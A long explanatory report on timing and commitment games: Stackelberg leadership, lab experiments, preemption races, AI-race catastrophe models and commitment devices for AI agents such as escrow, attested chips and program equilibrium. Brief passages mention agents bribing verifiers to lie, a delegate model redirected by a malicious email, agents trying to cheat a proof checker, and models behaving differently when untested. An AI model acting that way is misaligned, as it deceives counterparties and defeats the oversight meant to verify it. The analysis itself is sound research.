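Moving early is a dominant strategy because it earns more whatever the rival does: 64 instead of 36 if the rival is early, and 72 instead of 64 if the rival is late. Both firms therefore move early, produce 8 units each and earn 64, the same as if neither could move early. This does no harm because each firm learns the other's timing before it fixes its output, so a firm that finds it has no follower can still produce 8 instead of 12.

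### When moving early means fixing an output

Under the second set of rules, a firm that moves early must fix its output at that point, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits chooses its output after seeing what its rival has fixed or learning that its rival has waited too.

The game now has two equilibria in which one firm commits to 12 and the other waits and produces 6. In a third, both firms commit early to 8. Hamilton and Slutsky set that one aside because a firm never does worse by waiting than by committing to 8, and sometimes does better. Either choice earns 64 if the rival waits or commits to 8, but a firm that waits can adapt if the rival commits to any other quantity. They therefore predicted that one firm would lead and the other would follow, but the theory doesn't determine which. If both try to lead, each produces 12 and earns nothing, an outcome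 economists call Stackelberg warfare.

Two identical firms with no way to settle who leads might each leave it to chance. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, found the equilibrium of this kind for a market where firms produce whole units. Suppose the rival commits to 10 units with probability *p* and otherwise waits. A firm that also commits to 10 earns 40 if the two clash and 70 if the rival waits. A firm that waits earns 49 against a committed rival, by producing 7, and 64 if both wait. The two choices are equally good when

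40*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 49*p* + 64(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 2/5. Each firm then expects to earn 58. Committing to 12 would be worse, at 52.8 on average, because it earns 72 if the rival waits but only 24 if the rival has committed to 10.

Each firm would have earned 64 if neither had been able to commit early, so the opportunity to commit lowers each firm's earnings by 6 on average. Nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from the 16% of cases in which both commit. The rest comes from the 48% of cases in which only one does, because a leader and follower together earn 119, while two firms that wait earn 128.

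The exact figure of 58 depends on firms producing only whole units. Huck and colleagues note that if firms could produce fractions of a unit, no equilibrium would have them mix between waiting and a single output. But firms that randomize between waiting and committing to more than 8 units would still expect to earn less than 64. A firm that waits earns 64 if its rival also waits and less if the rival has committed to more than 8, so waiting earns less than 64 on average. Committing can't earn more on average than waiting, or the firm would always commit.

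Agreeing on a leader would avoid clashes but would not bring each firm's expected profit back to 64. If the two firms tossed a coin and the winner led with 12 units, each would expect a profit of only 54, the average of the leader's 72 and the follower's 36.

The problem can be worse with more firms. Huck and colleagues cite a result by Matsumura (1998) that under these rules either every firm commits early or all but one do. In an example computed for this text, a third identical firm joins the market. If no firm could commit early, each would produce 6 units and earn 36. In one equilibrium with early commitment, two firms commit to 8 units each, and the third waits and produces 4. The leaders each earn 32 and the follower earns 16, so even the leaders do worse than they would without early commitment. If either leader waited instead, its profit would fall further, to about 28.

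### Why the lower-cost firm should lead

Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the leader's advantage in 1934, thought that theory could not generally predict which firm would become the leader. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996; journal version 1999), van Damme and Hurkens used the fear of a clash, which Schelling saw as a reason to hold back, to predict who would lead when two firms have different costs. They argued that the lower-cost firm will commit, because committing is less risky for it, and the other will wait.

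In an example computed for this report from their formulas, one firm has a unit cost of 6 and the other has a unit cost of 8. The low-cost firm would produce 13 units if it moved first, and the high-cost firm would produce 10 if it did.

| | High-cost firm commits to 10 | High-cost firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm commits to 13 | 13, −10 | 84.5, 20.3 |
| Low-cost firm waits | 49, 50 | 75.1, 44.4 |

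*The low-cost firm's profit comes first.*

If its rival waits, the low-cost firm gains 9.4 by committing, while the high-cost firm gains 5.6. If its rival has committed, the low-cost firm loses 36 by also committing instead of following, and the high-cost firm loses about 30. The low-cost firm should therefore commit if it thinks its rival is less than about 21% likely to commit. For the high-cost firm, the limit is about 16%. The low-cost firm loses somewhat more in a clash but gains so much more from leading that it can accept a higher risk.

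Van Damme and Hurkens used risk dominance, a criterion developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that selects the less risky of two equilibria. When each firm has only two choices, one multiplies what each firm would lose if it alone abandoned the equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. The product is about 284 if the low-cost firm leads and 200 if the high-cost firm leads.

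This shortcut can mislead when firms can commit to any output. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore also analysed the full game, using a procedure in which the firms start out unsure which equilibrium they are in and gradually revise their expectations until their plans are consistent. The low-cost firm also led in this analysis.

Their prediction depends on how many chances the firms have to commit. With two chances, the low-cost firm can safely let the first one pass, because it will lead at the second if nobody has committed by then. But the high-cost firm can work this out, so it commits at the first chance without risking a clash and becomes the leader. A third chance gives the lead back to the low-cost firm. Van Damme and Hurkens took this as a sign that a few fixed periods are a poor model of commitment, and planned to study firms that can commit at any moment, as in a true race.

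Differences other than cost could also decide who leads. In models that van Damme and Hurkens review, the leader may be the firm that knows more about demand, or the one that is less risk-averse.

### What people did when they could choose

Huck and colleagues tested the second set of rules on 70 students at Humboldt University in 1998, pairing them at random each round. Thirty of the students could choose any whole output from 3 to 15 and played 30 rounds. They committed early in 543 of 890 choices (61%), well above the 40% in the mixed equilibrium. But only 53 of those early choices (9.8%) were for the full leader output of 12, while outputs of 8 and 10 each made up about a quarter. In only 24 of 445 markets did one firm commit to a leader's output while the other waited and gave its best response.

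Huck and colleagues wanted to know whether the first version had been too complicated, so the other 40 students played ten rounds in which they could choose only 6, 8 or 12 units. These students committed early only 34% of the time, and leader-and-follower equilibria were as rare as in the first version, at 10 of 200 markets. In almost half of the markets, both students produced 8 units.

| First-period choice | Average earnings, outputs from 3 to 15 | Average earnings, outputs of 6, 8 or 12 |
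|---|---|---|
| Commit to 6 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| Commit to 8 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| Commit to 10 | 52.2 | not available |
| Commit to 12 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Wait | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Committing to 12 was the worst of these choices in both versions, mainly because followers did not cut their output as theory predicts. In theory, a follower produces half a unit less for each extra unit from the leader. In the first 15 rounds of the longer version, followers produced only about 0.15 units less. In the last 15 rounds, they produced about 0.44 units more, in effect treating outputs as complements rather than substitutes. On that last estimate, a leader who produced 12 would have faced about 10 units instead of the predicted 6 and earned about 25. A leader who produced 6 would have faced about 7 and earned about 65.

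These followers punished high outputs more than followers did in the group's earlier experiment, where the experimenters had assigned the roles. Perhaps followers resent a leader who took the position more than one who was given it. One student nearly always waited, and copied the leader's output in every round but one. Another committed to an output of 12 in half of the rounds, mostly early on, but produced only 8 in the last ten rounds.

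Müller (2006) tried a third set of rules, in which firms could produce in both periods. As Hildenbrand describes it, each firm saw the other's first-period output and could then add to its own but not reduce it. Theory again predicted one leader and one follower. Only 8 of 250 pairs of outputs came within 10% of that prediction, and experienced players produced no more in total than players who chose simultaneously. Müller kept the same pairs together for 25 rounds, so they had time to settle on a leader.

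Cost differences also did little to help people settle on a leader. In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) gave students unit costs of 6 or 8, as in the example above, and let them choose when to produce. The results covered 300 markets.

| Who committed early | Markets |
|---|---|
| Low-cost firm only | 94 |
| High-cost firm only | 53 |
| Both | 107 |
| Neither | 46 |

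Low-cost firms committed early more often than high-cost firms, in 201 markets compared with 160, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not grow with experience. Low-cost firms that committed early produced 9 units on average, the same as if the firms had chosen simultaneously, and only 16 of the 201 chose the full leader output of 13. Both firms often committed early, but this rarely started a war because most chose moderate outputs.

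In the 2006 experiment, Fonseca and colleagues used the first set of rules, under which everyone should move early. Among students whose partners changed at random, the share who moved early rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. It stayed near 50% among students who kept the same partner.

Actual earnings help explain why so many students still moved late. In the last ten rounds with changing partners, leaders earned 48.7 on average and followers 46.3, while students who moved at the same time earned about 56, whether both moved early or both moved late. Moving early was therefore no longer dominant, because a student whose partner was going to move late did better by moving late too.

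Fonseca and colleagues were surprised by how little behaviour changed between rules under which firms only announced a time and rules under which they had to fix an output to move early. The larger output averaged 1.33 times the smaller under the first rules and 1.27 times under the second, whereas theory predicts equal outputs under the first and very unequal ones under the second. The students playing the firms moved early at similar rates under both, at least for the first 20 rounds.

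### Why so few people led

Failed coordination may play a part, since either firm could be the leader and nothing marks one out, but it can't be the main explanation. Huck and colleagues found signs of it in about a quarter of the markets in the longer version of their experiment. When students had only three outputs to choose from, coordination failures were rare, yet leaders were no more common. Students with unequal costs could have used that difference to settle who led, but largely didn't. Under the announcement rules there is only one equilibrium, yet more than a quarter of the choices were still late at the end.

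Dislike of unequal outcomes explains the followers' behaviour better. *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets* (Santos-Pinto, 2008) adds this motive to Hamilton and Slutsky's second game. If the dislike is strong enough, the equilibria with one leader disappear. Many others appear in which both firms move early and produce the same amount, which can be low, moderate or very high. Even a mild dislike of being behind could make followers punish a leader, because producing one unit too many reduces their own profit far less than it reduces the leader's.

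This explanation doesn't account for people who waited when they could have moved early, as Santos-Pinto acknowledges in later work. It also fits the results with unequal costs less well. High-cost followers there mostly gave their best response, perhaps because the difference in costs made unequal profits seem more acceptable. Low-cost firms could have exploited this by producing more, but most still chose moderate outputs. They may have expected more punishment than they would have received, or may not have found the possible gain worth the trouble.

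*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) explains the timing by limits on how far people reason about each other. In the model, some players choose at random. A player who thinks one step ahead expects every rival to be random, so an early commitment can't influence anyone, and this player waits to respond to the rival's move. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects a mixture of random players and players who wait. If the mixture includes enough players who wait, the two-step player commits early, but to 10 units instead of 12, because 12 would give a poor payoff against a random rival who also moved early.

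The model therefore accounts for both the people who wait and the many early choices of 10. When it is fitted to Huck and colleagues' results, with some allowance for mistakes, the average is 1.29 steps of reasoning over the first five rounds and 1.69 over all 30, similar to estimates from other games. The model also fits the results better than one in which some people play the mixed equilibrium, some commit to 8 and the rest choose at random.

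But limited reasoning doesn't explain followers' behavior well. Followers know the leader's output and have a table of profits, so they can find their best response without reasoning about what the leader might be thinking. They also moved further from their best responses as they gained experience, when mistakes should have become less common. Limited reasoning probably explains some of the timing of people's moves, and dislike of inequality explains more of how they responded.

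Some people may also like to wait. In a questionnaire after the 2006 experiment, one student wrote about starting in the second period to choose the best payoff after learning the other firm's decision. That would have been a good reason in the price market, where followers do better than leaders, but in the quantity market waiting to see the leader's output usually meant taking the weaker position of follower. The stakes were also small. In the experiment with unequal costs, students who moved early at the same time as their rivals would have earned only 12.5% more, or about 35 pence, by waiting and giving their best response.

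### Which of these reasons might be missing in AI agents

An agent that cared only about its owner's profit would not punish an aggressive leader if the two would never meet again. It would respond to 12 units with 6, however unequal the result. A rival that knew this could expect to earn 72 by leading with 12, while students who committed to 12 earned 32.5 on average. Committing to a high output would therefore be more tempting, and both sides would be more likely to do it at once. In Huck and colleagues' longer version, both students committed to 10 or more in less than 7% of markets, compared with 16% in the mixed equilibrium for firms that care only about profit.

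A developer could deliberately give an agent the same habit, so that it matched a rival's high output instead of yielding. This would sometimes reduce the agent's profit a little, but rivals that knew about the habit would have less reason to commit to a high output.

Agents may also reason further ahead than the students did, but that would not necessarily settle who should lead. A firm should commit if it expects its rival to wait, and wait if it expects its rival to commit, so each further step of reasoning reverses the answer. Two such agents still need some difference between them, or an agreed rule, to decide which one leads.

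Copies of the same model might face the same costs and have the same information, in which case nothing in their situation marks one of them as the leader. But each copy may be able to count on the other to make the same choice. Each would then earn nothing if both committed to 12 and 64 if both waited, so both would have a reason to wait. Agents from different developers could not rely on making the same choice, so each would have to guess whether the other was about to commit.

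## How a race to be first uses up the prize

In the timing games described so far, firms had only a few chances to commit. If two firms can commit at any moment, each can respond to the other's planned date by choosing a slightly earlier one. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out the result for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper over time, which is a reason to wait, but the first firm to adopt takes profit from its rival. With two firms, the threat of being beaten brings the first adoption forward until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

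### Undercutting the rival's date

An example computed for this text uses the profits from the earlier quantity market, where a leader earns 72, a follower earns 36, and each firm earns 64 if neither commits. Suppose that committing early has an extra cost, perhaps because the firm has to pay for faster construction. The cost starts at 72 and falls over time, so leading at time *t* is worth

72 − 72*e*^(−*t*).

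Following is worth 36 whenever the leader moves. Each firm sees at once if the other has committed.

| Time of commitment | Extra cost | Value of leading | Gain over following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.5 | 45.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 62.3 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 68.4 | 32.4 |

A firm with the sole right to lead would wait until the extra cost had almost disappeared and earn nearly 72. Without that right, if one firm plans to lead at time 3, its rival does better to lead at 2.9 and earn 68.0 than to follow and earn 36. The first firm would then do better to lead at 2.8. This undercutting continues until time 0.69, when leading and following both earn 36. One firm leads at that point and the other follows.

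Economists call this loss rent dissipation. The leader spends its whole advantage over the follower on moving first, so the two firms earn 72 between them, compared with 108 if one had led at no extra cost and 128 if neither had committed.

The firms can't avoid this just by agreeing to wait. After about time 2.2, leading is worth more than 64, so a firm that trusted its rival to wait forever would eventually lead. The rival can foresee this and would move sooner, which would start the undercutting again.

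Fudenberg and Tirole's second result is that both firms may wait if the gain from being first is small enough. Suppose a leader could earn at most 60, so that leading at time *t* was worth 60 − 60*e*^(−*t*). Leading would then always be worth less than the 64 from joint waiting, so a firm that expected its rival to wait would wait too. But the race would still be an equilibrium, now ending at time 0.92, because a firm that expected its rival to lead in the next moment would rather lead than earn 36. In Fudenberg and Tirole's own model, the patient outcome is for both firms to adopt late and together. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, notes that they gave several arguments for expecting that outcome when it is available.

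The equal payoffs found in two-firm races need not hold with three or more firms. The size of the loss also depends on how the firms compete afterwards. Riordan and Salant (1994) found that if two firms compete on price and can keep adopting new technologies, one firm makes every adoption and the race reduces the discounted value of profits to zero. This need not happen if they compete on quantity.

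Some races end before competitors waste much. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can deter rivals, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader.

There is also no race if following is worth more than leading. In *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), a firm that waits can bring out a better product. If the products can differ enough, one firm enters at the date that suits it best, and the other enters later and earns more. Neither wants to preempt the other, so they lose no profit by hurrying. The same is true of the earlier price market.

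### Doubt and secrecy

The undercutting depends on each firm being sure the other wants to lead. Hendricks instead supposed that a rival might be an "imitator", which can copy a technology but can't introduce it first. If the rival misses a good opportunity, a firm may conclude that the rival is an imitator and stop hurrying. This gives a firm that does want to lead a reason to hold back and pretend to be an imitator. In equilibrium, both firms wait beyond the date when the race would have ended, and after that each picks a random moment to lead.

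Any doubt about whether the rival is an imitator preserves some of the gain from waiting, but the amount varies a lot. In the example above, Hendricks's method gives each firm 39.6 instead of 36 if it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is an imitator, and 36.4 if it thinks the chance is 1%. The effect is much larger if the follower gains from delay too. If both payoffs rise linearly and the follower's rises 90% as fast as the leader's, a 1% doubt makes the firms wait through 63% of the time between the end of the original race and the leader's ideal date.

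People seem to have such doubts before they start playing. Hendricks cites McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. In theory the first player should end it immediately, but first players did so in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted a model in which players thought there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would never end the game first.

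Uncertainty about whether the technology will work can also slow firms down, because a follower can learn from the leader's experience. Hendricks shows that when there is little to gain from being first, both firms may delay too long, each hoping the other will try it. By contrast, *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that if demand is volatile enough, both firms invest together at the socially best date.

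Keeping progress secret also slows the race. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), two firms improve their inventions in random jumps until one files for a patent. If the firms can see each other's progress, each fears that the other is about to file and becomes willing to patent something less valuable. That makes the other more fearful, and the minimum value at which they will file drops at once. If progress is secret, this minimum starts higher and falls gradually, because a rival that has worked for longer is more likely to be ready to file.

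The race therefore lasts longer on average when progress is secret. It is still shorter than it would be if the firms shared their profits, at least when the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the quality of the winner's invention. A firm that wants to influence its rival must make its commitment visible, but both firms may be better off if neither can see how close the other is to committing.

### Does a disaster for everyone slow the race?

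Several recent models apply this reasoning to AI developers whose haste could cause a catastrophe. We might expect a larger catastrophe to make them more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't if everyone suffers the loss whoever moves first. The model has two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The prize is worth *V*, the leader pays a cost *I*, and the system is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't safe, each state loses *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

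leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which a state can avoid the war by not striking first. There the loss appears only in the attacker's payoff, so a larger loss does deter an attack.

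The algebra is correct, but it covers only leading and following. The figures below, computed for this report, add the case where neither state deploys and both get zero. The assumptions are a prize of 15, a cost of 9 and a 90% chance that the system is safe.

| Loss to each state in a catastrophe | Lead | Follow | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 100 | −5.5 | −10 | 0 |
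| 1,000 | −95.5 | −100 | 0 |

Leading always yields 4.5 more than following, as Tan's argument implies, but the size of the catastrophe determines whether restraint can be an equilibrium. When the loss is 20, a state gains by deploying even if its rival would have waited. Once the loss reaches 100, leading yields less than joint waiting, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's second result, so a state that expects its rival to wait does better to wait too.

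In the last two rows, Tan would place the states in the "suicide region", where each deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. This conclusion holds only if each state is convinced that the other will deploy. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and mentions a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that found stable cooperation when states choose before a race begins. The model's thresholds also come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, without calculating the value of continued waiting.

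The cancellation also requires that holding back does not make the eventual deployment safer. In the model, safety improves with research time, but the comparison gives leading and following the same probability of safety. Suppose holding back delayed deployment enough to raise this probability from 90% to 95%. With a loss of 100, a state's expected payoff from following would then be −5 instead of −10, which is better than the −5.5 from leading.

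A state that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This reason gets stronger as the possible loss grows. By the same formula, a state that trusts its rival's safety work more than its own has a reason to let the rival lead. Tan also lists as a limitation the assumption that both states would lose the same amount, but the cancellation doesn't need it, because each state compares only its own losses.

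### When stopping reduces the danger

Shared risk has a different effect when firms can end it by stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that raise their profits by developing a technology further, at the risk of a disaster that would end profits for both. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and a firm that stops developing it can't start again.

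If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite date in every equilibrium. At that date, the risk of disaster per unit of time has reached the rate at which a firm could raise its profit by continuing alone. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. A higher risk makes that date earlier, so the shared loss does restrain the firms in this case.

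This result may not hold if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival finds out. If that takes long enough, racing until disaster strikes is also an equilibrium. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, racing leads to disaster after one period on average, but it is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. Even a small chance that the rival will find out before disaster strikes makes stopping worthwhile, because a firm's future is worth about 10 times its current profit per period if both stop and only about 1.2 times if both keep racing.

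Distrust is a more serious problem in this example. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together at an agreed date. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they can't, because a firm loses little by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Both then race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. If the average delay is below about 0.56 periods, stopping is possible again, because it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow.

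Doubt about a rival can therefore slow down a race, as in Hendricks's model, where a firm relaxes because its rival may never want to lead. It can also speed up a race, as it does here, because a firm keeps going when its rival may never want to stop.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can each speed up or slow down development at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, always racing is an equilibrium, and keeping pace with safety research indefinitely is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. If the risk is high, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

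A firm may have a more advanced system in its laboratory than it has released. At intermediate levels of risk, if this gap can last too long, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, and the agreement to keep pace may fail. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that secrecy slows a race, but the firms in their model had no agreement to enforce. Their race ends with the first patent, so hidden progress only makes each firm less afraid of losing. Firms that hold back only if others do need to see whether the others are holding back.

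### From companies and states to agents

These models describe companies and states that develop technology over long periods, but the undercutting argument should also apply to software agents that bind themselves to a bargaining position. It requires only that being first brings an advantage and that acting early has a drawback. For an agent, the main drawback might be having less time to think. If 72*e*^(−*t*) is the expected loss from choosing a commitment too hastily, the race in the first example ends with a commitment worth half of what it could have been. This would be the kind of commitment race that Kokotajlo describes.

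If agents lose nothing by committing early, each will try to commit before the other, until both try to commit at the first opportunity. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms avoid a clash because each can respond at once to the other's move. If two agents need time to verify each other's commitments, both might bind themselves, and they could then suffer losses that occur only when both commit.

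Tan's cancellation argument probably applies to few bargaining problems between agents. It applies only if the harm is equally likely whichever agent commits first. In Chicken, a driver who swerves avoids the crash, so a worse crash is a stronger reason to swerve, as in the nuclear standoff.

Agents that can read each other's code may also have fewer of the doubts that slow Hendricks's firms. Two copies of the same model would each know whether the other wanted to lead, so neither could pass for an imitator. But agents could also see from the code that a rival will stop if they do, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms have to infer from delayed news.

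## How AI agents could bind themselves

AI agents can race to commit only if they can bind themselves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change an agent's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of its options. Engineers can build both kinds for software. Most of these devices act on an agent's money or its access to tools and leave its reasoning unchanged.

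### Code, delegates, contracts, deposits and chips

The simplest way to bind an agent is to publish its signed source code for anyone to read. But Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that the owner may change the code after others have inspected it. Agents built on language models pose a further problem because their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that other agents cannot make sense of these weights even when they have them. A cryptographic proof can show that an agent is running a particular set of weights, but Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such proofs at the time made networks as small as GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower.

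An owner can also appoint a delegate, such as a language model that bargains on the owner's behalf, and show the other side the delegate's instructions. However, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) stress in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that instructions are only text, which cannot make an agent comply. The delegate may make mistakes, or a malicious email may redirect it. The owner can also replace the instructions moments after the other side audits them. A third party could vouch for what the agent is running, though Sun and colleagues warn that agents might bribe the third party to lie.

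A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Once deployed, it runs automatically, and its author can't stop it unless the code allows it. On most blockchains, anyone can read the program. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet, but a smart contract needs no third party. It directly controls only what is on the blockchain, mostly money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that a smart contract can enforce a spending limit or a settlement rule, but that blockchains do not make agents trustworthy.

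A contract can also bind an agent's conduct elsewhere if it holds money in escrow. The owner deposits a sum and loses it if the agent breaks its commitment. In the earlier quantity market, a deposit of more than 16 would hold a firm to an output of 12 even if its rival produced 8. Rivals can check the deposit, and the owner can escape the commitment only by giving up the money. But somebody has to tell the contract how much the firm produced, and that person could make a mistake or take a bribe. A deposit has the advantage of penalising the owner rather than the agent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) observes that language-model agents typically exist for only one task, so penalising them is pointless.

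Attested hardware locks in which program is running. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter the program. The chip issues a signed statement of what code it is running, which outsiders can verify. Schlegel and Sun report that this protection slows recent NVIDIA chips by less than 7%, so it is practical for language models. However, researchers have shown that attackers can extract secrets from this area by measuring timing and memory use. The operator can also switch the machine off, or run another copy of the agent elsewhere with different orders.

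Ciliberto and colleagues combine several of these methods in a system they call the Airlock. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. In their example, a travel agency's agent can spend at most €2,000 and can send a family's passport only to the consulate. The agency receives €300 from escrow once the agent proves it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa. These limits hold even if the agent tries to cheat, provided the proof checker, the Airlock's software and its descriptions of outside services are correct. Because the Airlock works mainly by blocking actions, it is better suited to enforcing a promise not to do something than a threat to do something.

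### Programs that read each other

A program can also base its action on the text of another program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Each player submits this program:

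```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two programs have the same text, so both cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits a program with different text, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The same method could keep both firms limiting their output in the quantity market. If each firm's program produces 6 units against an exact copy of itself and 8 against any other program, both firms earn 72. A firm that submitted a different program could earn at most 64.

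Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the quantity market, a firm can hold its rival's profit to zero by producing 24 units, so programs could sustain any division of the joint profit of 144, including 132 for one firm and 12 for the other. The theorem doesn't determine which division the firms will reach. Two developers could each submit a program that demands the larger share, much as Schelling's bargainers could send letters that cross in the post.

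Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because it cooperates only with an exact copy. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other.

One repair is for the program to look for a proof of what the other will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is great enough, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" would be true if it were provable. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees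 that when we can prove this about a statement, we can prove the statement itself.

A program that requires proof before it cooperates has an advantage over one that requires proof before it defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two meet, the first defects and the second cooperates.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move, but has a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation. That chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5%, a chain of simulations contains 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies it. With the payoffs above, a program that always defected would earn only 1.2 on average against this one.

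Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that simulation-based and proof-based programs can cooperate with each other, so developers don't all have to choose the same method. Simulation is harder with three players because each simulation then starts 1.9 more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which makes the simulations stop together.

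Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, but simulating one only requires running it. Lin and colleagues instead have agents write their strategies as ordinary code that a language model can interpret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do the same in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

All these methods fail if an agent can change its behaviour without the other side noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, reading each other's programs adds no new equilibrium outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect, as they would in the ordinary game. Testing a model from outside doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

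### Commitments about commitments

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) examines the effects of "absolute commitments", which are irrevocable and may depend on what other agents have committed to. Its example is the letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then cause the attack it was meant to deter.

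*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) provides the underlying model. Agents commit in turn by removing branches from the tree of possible moves, and an earlier commitment can depend on later ones. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, since an agent can remove nothing.

In the simplest example, an owner can give a coin to a rival or keep it. If the owner keeps it, the rival can destroy them both. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin because the rival would not carry out the threat. If the rival commits first to carrying it out, the owner hands over the coin. But if the owner commits first to keeping the coin whatever happens, the rival gains nothing by making the threat.

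An escrow contract for digital goods shows what a leader can do when its follower can also commit. The buyer and seller each deposit 3, and the buyer also deposits the price of 10. The item is worth 15 to the buyer. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract can check whether the seller sent the right item. The buyer loses their deposit if the item was right, and the seller loses theirs if it was wrong.

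| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | Accepts | 5 | 10 |
| Right item | Disputes | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong item | Accepts | −10 | 10 |
| Wrong item | Disputes | 0 | −3 |

*Amounts chosen for this text. The seller's gain leaves out what the item was worth to the seller.*

Without commitments, the buyer would accept the right item and dispute a wrong one, so the seller sends the right one. If the seller commits first, the worst it can threaten is a payoff of 0, because the buyer can always get 0 by disputing a wrong item. The seller can therefore force either outcome that gives the buyer more than 0, including the one in which the buyer disputes a correct delivery. It can also send a wrong item that the buyer disputes, but it cannot make the buyer accept a wrong item. Game theorists use the term "inducible region" for the set of outcomes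 that a leader, the player who commits first, can bring about.

To force the false dispute, the seller commits to sending the right item only if the buyer has committed to disputing it, and to sending a wrong item otherwise. The buyer gains 2 by complying, instead of 0. The seller earns 10 with or without the dispute, so this attack relies on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that a seller with nothing to lose would choose to harm the buyer. It also works only if the buyer can make commitments, because a buyer who could not would accept the right item when it arrived.

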